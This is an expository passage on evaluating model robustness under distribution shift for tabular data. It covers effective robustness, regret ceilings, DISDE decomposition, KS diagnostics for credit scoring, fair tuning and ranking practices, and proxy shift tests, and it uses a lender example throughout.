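The gap does matter if the shift in deployment may be stronger than the one tested. If each model's drop in score grew in proportion to the shift, A and B would both score 0.75 when the shift was 1.5 times as strong, and B would score higher under stronger shifts. Real drops are seldom proportional, so testing several strengths is safer than extrapolating from one.

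Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for a model's starting accuracy. They plot the OOD accuracy of many standard models, trained without any special robustness method, against their ID accuracy and fit a line β to the points. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

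ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Suppose the line for the lender's task is β(x) = 0.35 + 0.5x. It predicts 0.80 for model A, which scored exactly that, and 0.74 for model B, which scored 0.76. B's gap is 8 points smaller than A's, but the line predicts 6 of those points from B's lower ID accuracy. Only the other 2 count as robustness. (Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting accuracies to log-odds, which stretches the scale near 100%.)

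A model with high effective robustness can still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of a model with a robustness method minus that of the same model without it. On a test of small changes between video frames, image models trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The training had, on average, lowered their accuracy on this test.

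For tabular data, the line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy is often unreliable. Its R² was 0.95 to 1.00 on three of Taori and colleagues' image shifts, but ranges from 0.04 to 0.84 in Liu and colleagues' fits on census and traffic data. When R² is 0.04, ID accuracy predicts almost nothing about OOD accuracy, and a model's effective robustness is little more than its OOD accuracy minus the average model's. The line also has to be fitted to models trained on one task, not to a mix of tasks like TableShift's.

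### A harder population or a failing model

None of these measures shows whether the lost accuracy was recoverable. To find out, a researcher can refit the same kind of model on labelled rows from the new population and test it on other rows from that population. For the lender, refitting recovered none of the lost accuracy under covariate shift but two-thirds of it under concept shift.

Relative regret uses the refitted score as its ceiling. If the best refitted model reaches 0.82, model A's relative regret is 0.20/0.18 − 1 = 11% and model B's is 33%. Liu and colleagues instead compare each model with the best of its own class. If B's class reaches only 0.77 when refitted, B's regret is 0.24/0.23 − 1 = 4%, and B looks more robust than A again. Using a separate ceiling for each class is reasonable for diagnosing one model, but comparing designs requires the same ceiling for all of them. The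 refit also needs enough rows, because a weak refitted model makes every frozen model's regret look too small.

The ceiling shows how much loss is avoidable, not why it happened. DISDE, the method that WhyShift used, does show why. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky give its three terms these meanings:

1. Some familiar kinds of row are harder than others, and the new data contain more of them.
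2. The relation of label to features has changed for rows that are common in both datasets.
3. The new data contain rows that were rare or absent in training, and the model does badly on them.

Only the second term is concept shift. To check the method, they built shifts with known causes in the task of predicting employment from census data. The table gives the accuracy loss, in points, that DISDE assigned to each term, with standard errors.

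| Shift | Harder familiar rows | Changed relation | Rare or unseen rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education column removed | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Only people aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 17.2 ± 0.3 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under to everyone | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 1.0 | 5.2 ± 0.6 |

The method identified the right cause each time, and each cause had a different remedy. Restoring the education column raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The model trained only on young people improved from 66% to 73% with training rows from all ages. Where older people were scarce in the training data, reweighting the existing rows was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

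The share of the loss assigned to concept shift depends on the order in which a method changes the two parts of the distribution. When the lender's mix moved to 20/80 and B's default rate fell to 40%, DISDE assigned 29% of the loss to concept shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) changes the mix first and then the default rate, which gives 47%. Changing the default rate first would give 12%. All three calculations are correct, but shares from studies that use different orders are not comparable.

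DISDE is also limited to comparing two populations at a time, needs some overlap between them, and applies only to errors that average over rows. This excludes F1, worst-group scores, and ROC AUC, which compares pairs of rows. Newer methods aim for more detail. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for subgroups with an unusually large loss, above a minimum size that an expert sets in advance. SGShift, from *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), looks for the smallest set of features that can be used to correct the old model and recover the lost performance.

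For credit models, Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, puts the checks in a fixed order. The score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters whose scores fall below the same cut-off. The steps are:

1. Resample the old and new records many times to get an interval for the change in KS, and investigate only if the whole interval lies beyond the bank's alarm threshold.
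2. Remove the effect of products and sales channels that are new, discontinued or differently mixed.
3. Reweight the old records so that their features match the new ones.
4. Attribute whatever drop remains to the model.

At the lender, 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters were in the low-risk group A, so KS was 0.50. When the mix moves to 20/80, those shares become 36% and 4%, and KS falls to 0.32. Reweighting the old records to the new mix also gives 0.32, so the procedure attributes none of the drop to the model. If A's default rate rises to 70% instead, KS falls to 0.07. The mix hasn't changed, so reweighting leaves KS at 0.50, and the procedure attributes the whole drop to the model. Wang has tested the procedure only on simulated data.

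### Conditions of a fair contest

Every method in a comparison needs the same tuning budget. On BeyondArena, CatBoost was 83 Elo points ahead of RealMLP when both used default settings, but RealMLP led by 13 when both were tuned. A study that tuned only RealMLP would have reported a 63-point lead for it. Equal budgets are hard to define. Gardner and colleagues gave each method 100 trials, but a trial takes far longer for a large network than for LightGBM. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal and colleagues tried 8 settings for most methods, 12 for LightGBM and 3 for Gaussian processes. Tuning changed which method was best under hard shift on two of the benchmark's seven datasets.

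A fair comparison chooses settings without using target data. Tuning on target data is tempting because tuning on old data gave no consistent benefit under hard shift in the engineering benchmark. The gain on validation rows was almost unrelated to the gain on hard-shifted rows (correlation 0.04, against 0.40 under soft shift). One choice of kernel made the score of a Gaussian process method 419% worse on ship turbines and 60% better on buildings. A researcher who looked at the target scores could have picked the right kernel each time, but an engineer would not have those scores when choosing.

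Choosing settings by their target scores can also make a model look better through luck alone. Suppose 100 settings of model B all have a true OOD accuracy of 0.76, and a researcher reports the best score on 1,000 target rows. If the settings' errors were independent, the best score would average about 0.79, nearly level with model A. The real inflation is smaller because all the settings are scored on the same rows and make many of the same mistakes.

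Some users will have a few labelled rows from the new population, and Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from that population helps a lot. A study can imitate this situation by giving every model the same rows and letting it use them for both training and choosing settings. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of language-model features with XGBoost did not do this.

The same applies to retraining and delayed labels. Under concept shift, comparing a frozen forest with a foundation model that reads last month's outcomes would mainly measure the value of those outcomes. The splits also have to match the planned use, because random splits can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Grouping matters even within the training data. On the jet-engine records, setting prediction intervals with random rows instead of whole engines lowered coverage on new engines by 2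 to 6 points, without any shift.

Running several random seeds shows how much a result depends on randomness in training, but it adds no evidence about other populations. Lawal and colleagues ran five seeds on seven datasets and warn that their 35 pairs of results are not 35 independent cases. Uncertainty from the sample of test rows should have a separate interval, preferably for the difference between two models. For example, with 1,000 test rows, the 95% intervals for accuracies of 0.80 and 0.76 overlap. But if the models disagree on only 100 of those rows, and the first is right on 70 and the second on 30, the interval for the difference is about 2 to 6 percentage points, which excludes zero. If the interval is computed by resampling, related rows, such as several loans to one borrower, should stay together.

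Comparisons should report results for each type of shift before averaging them. In the engineering benchmark, Gaussian processes had the highest average coverage under hard shift but the lowest coverage on the air-quality data. Five of the seven datasets tested extrapolation. If only two had, another method might well have had the highest average.

### Average rank and worst case

Once the separate results are on the page, someone will still want one number. Suppose a lender tests two models on three shifts.

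| Accuracy after the shift | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| New region | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Later year | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Recession | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Average accuracy | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Worst case | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Average rank favours C because it counts a 2-point win as much as an 18-point defeat. It also depends on which other models are compared. If two added models finish between C and D in the recession and below both elsewhere, C's average rank becomes 2.00 while D's stays at 1.67, so the order reverses even though neither model has changed.

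The worst-case score has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a single shift. If that shift is hard for every model, the score mostly reflects the population rather than the model. How far each model falls below the best model on each shift is more informative. C's largest shortfall is 18 points and D's is 2, so D is the safer choice for a lender that can't tell which shift is coming.

Rankings reverse in the same way in real results. In the engineering benchmark, the random forest had the best average rank under hard shift on a score that combines prediction interval width with a penalty for misses, but its intervals contained none of the true values on the towing-tank data. In the tests within three US states in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, plain TabPFN had a higher average score than the first adapted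 version (79.6 against 79.2). The adapted version was ahead in two of the three states and had a better worst-state score (78.8 against 77.7) and a better average score on the worst-off group (71.1 against 66.8). A user who cares about the average resident of Massachusetts would still choose plain TabPFN, which led by 3 points there.

### Tests when no target data exist

Researchers often have no new population to test on before deployment, so they have to make a substitute from the data they have. *INCONVENIENT* (2026) distorts the training data instead of the test data. It sets aside half the rows as a fixed test set and trains models on biased samples like those that convenient data collection produces. Since the test rows never change, a drop in score can't come from a harder test population. The benchmark leaves out a stronger version of a shift if it lowers scores no more than a version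 already included, so its average drop in score probably overstates how much biased samples usually lower scores.

*Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* (Deeva, Amerkhanova and Kropacheva, 2025) proposes splitting a dataset so that the training and test rows differ as much as possible in a meta-feature, a number that describes a whole dataset, such as how much the columns reveal about the label (mutual information). An evolutionary algorithm generates many splits, keeps those with the largest difference and a similar balance of classes, and varies them further. Splits on mutual information, class concentration and joint entropy lowered scores for every model, while splits on the spread or entropy of the features alone had little effect.

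They checked the splits against real shifts. The table gives XGBoost's F1. The third column shows its lowest F1 over the meta-features tried, and the fourth shows its F1 on splits based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of distance between distributions.

| Dataset | Random split | Meta-feature split | MMD split | Real shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.335 | 0.633 |
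| Taxi | 0.778 | 0.592 | 0.564 | 0.655 |
| Income | 0.716 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.488 |
| California | 0.869 | 0.831 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| Accidents | 0.863 | 0.725 | 0.673 | 0.730 |

The random split missed the real score by 0.16 on average, the MMD split by 0.13 and the meta-feature split by 0.08. For logistic regression, the meta-feature split was hardly better than the random split, with average errors of 0.15 and 0.18.

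A proxy test can misjudge the size of the loss and still pick the right model. With four models to choose from, the random split identified the one that did best under the real shift on one dataset out of five, and the meta-feature and MMD splits did so on four each. This is encouraging, but some of the margins were under 0.01, and each model's lowest score may come from a different split, so the models may not have been tested on the same rows. On the taxi data, invariant risk minimisation, a robust training method, scored best on the meta-feature split with 0.773 but came last under the real shift with 0.637.

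Where the splits predicted poorly, Deeva and colleagues generated synthetic rows whose meta-features matched those of the new population. XGBoost scored between 0.625 and 0.641 on the synthetic electricity data, close to its 0.633 on the real data. On the synthetic California data it scored at most 0.713, compared with 0.738 on the real data. One of the meta-features, mutual information with the label, can't be computed without labels, so a lender with no outcomes from a new market would have to guess it.

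The design of a shift can also unintentionally favour one kind of model. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, includes only images that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified, so the test is built around that network's weaknesses. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on the set, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy. To a lesser degree, TableShift's choice of tasks disadvantages boosted trees, and the Gaussian noise in Zuin and Veloso's tests favours the Rashomon ensemble.

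A tester can reduce this bias by choosing the shifts before seeing any scores and keeping those that turn out to be harmless. If the shifts must be filtered, the filter should use the errors of several different kinds of model. Even then, success on artificial shifts is weak evidence of robustness to natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.
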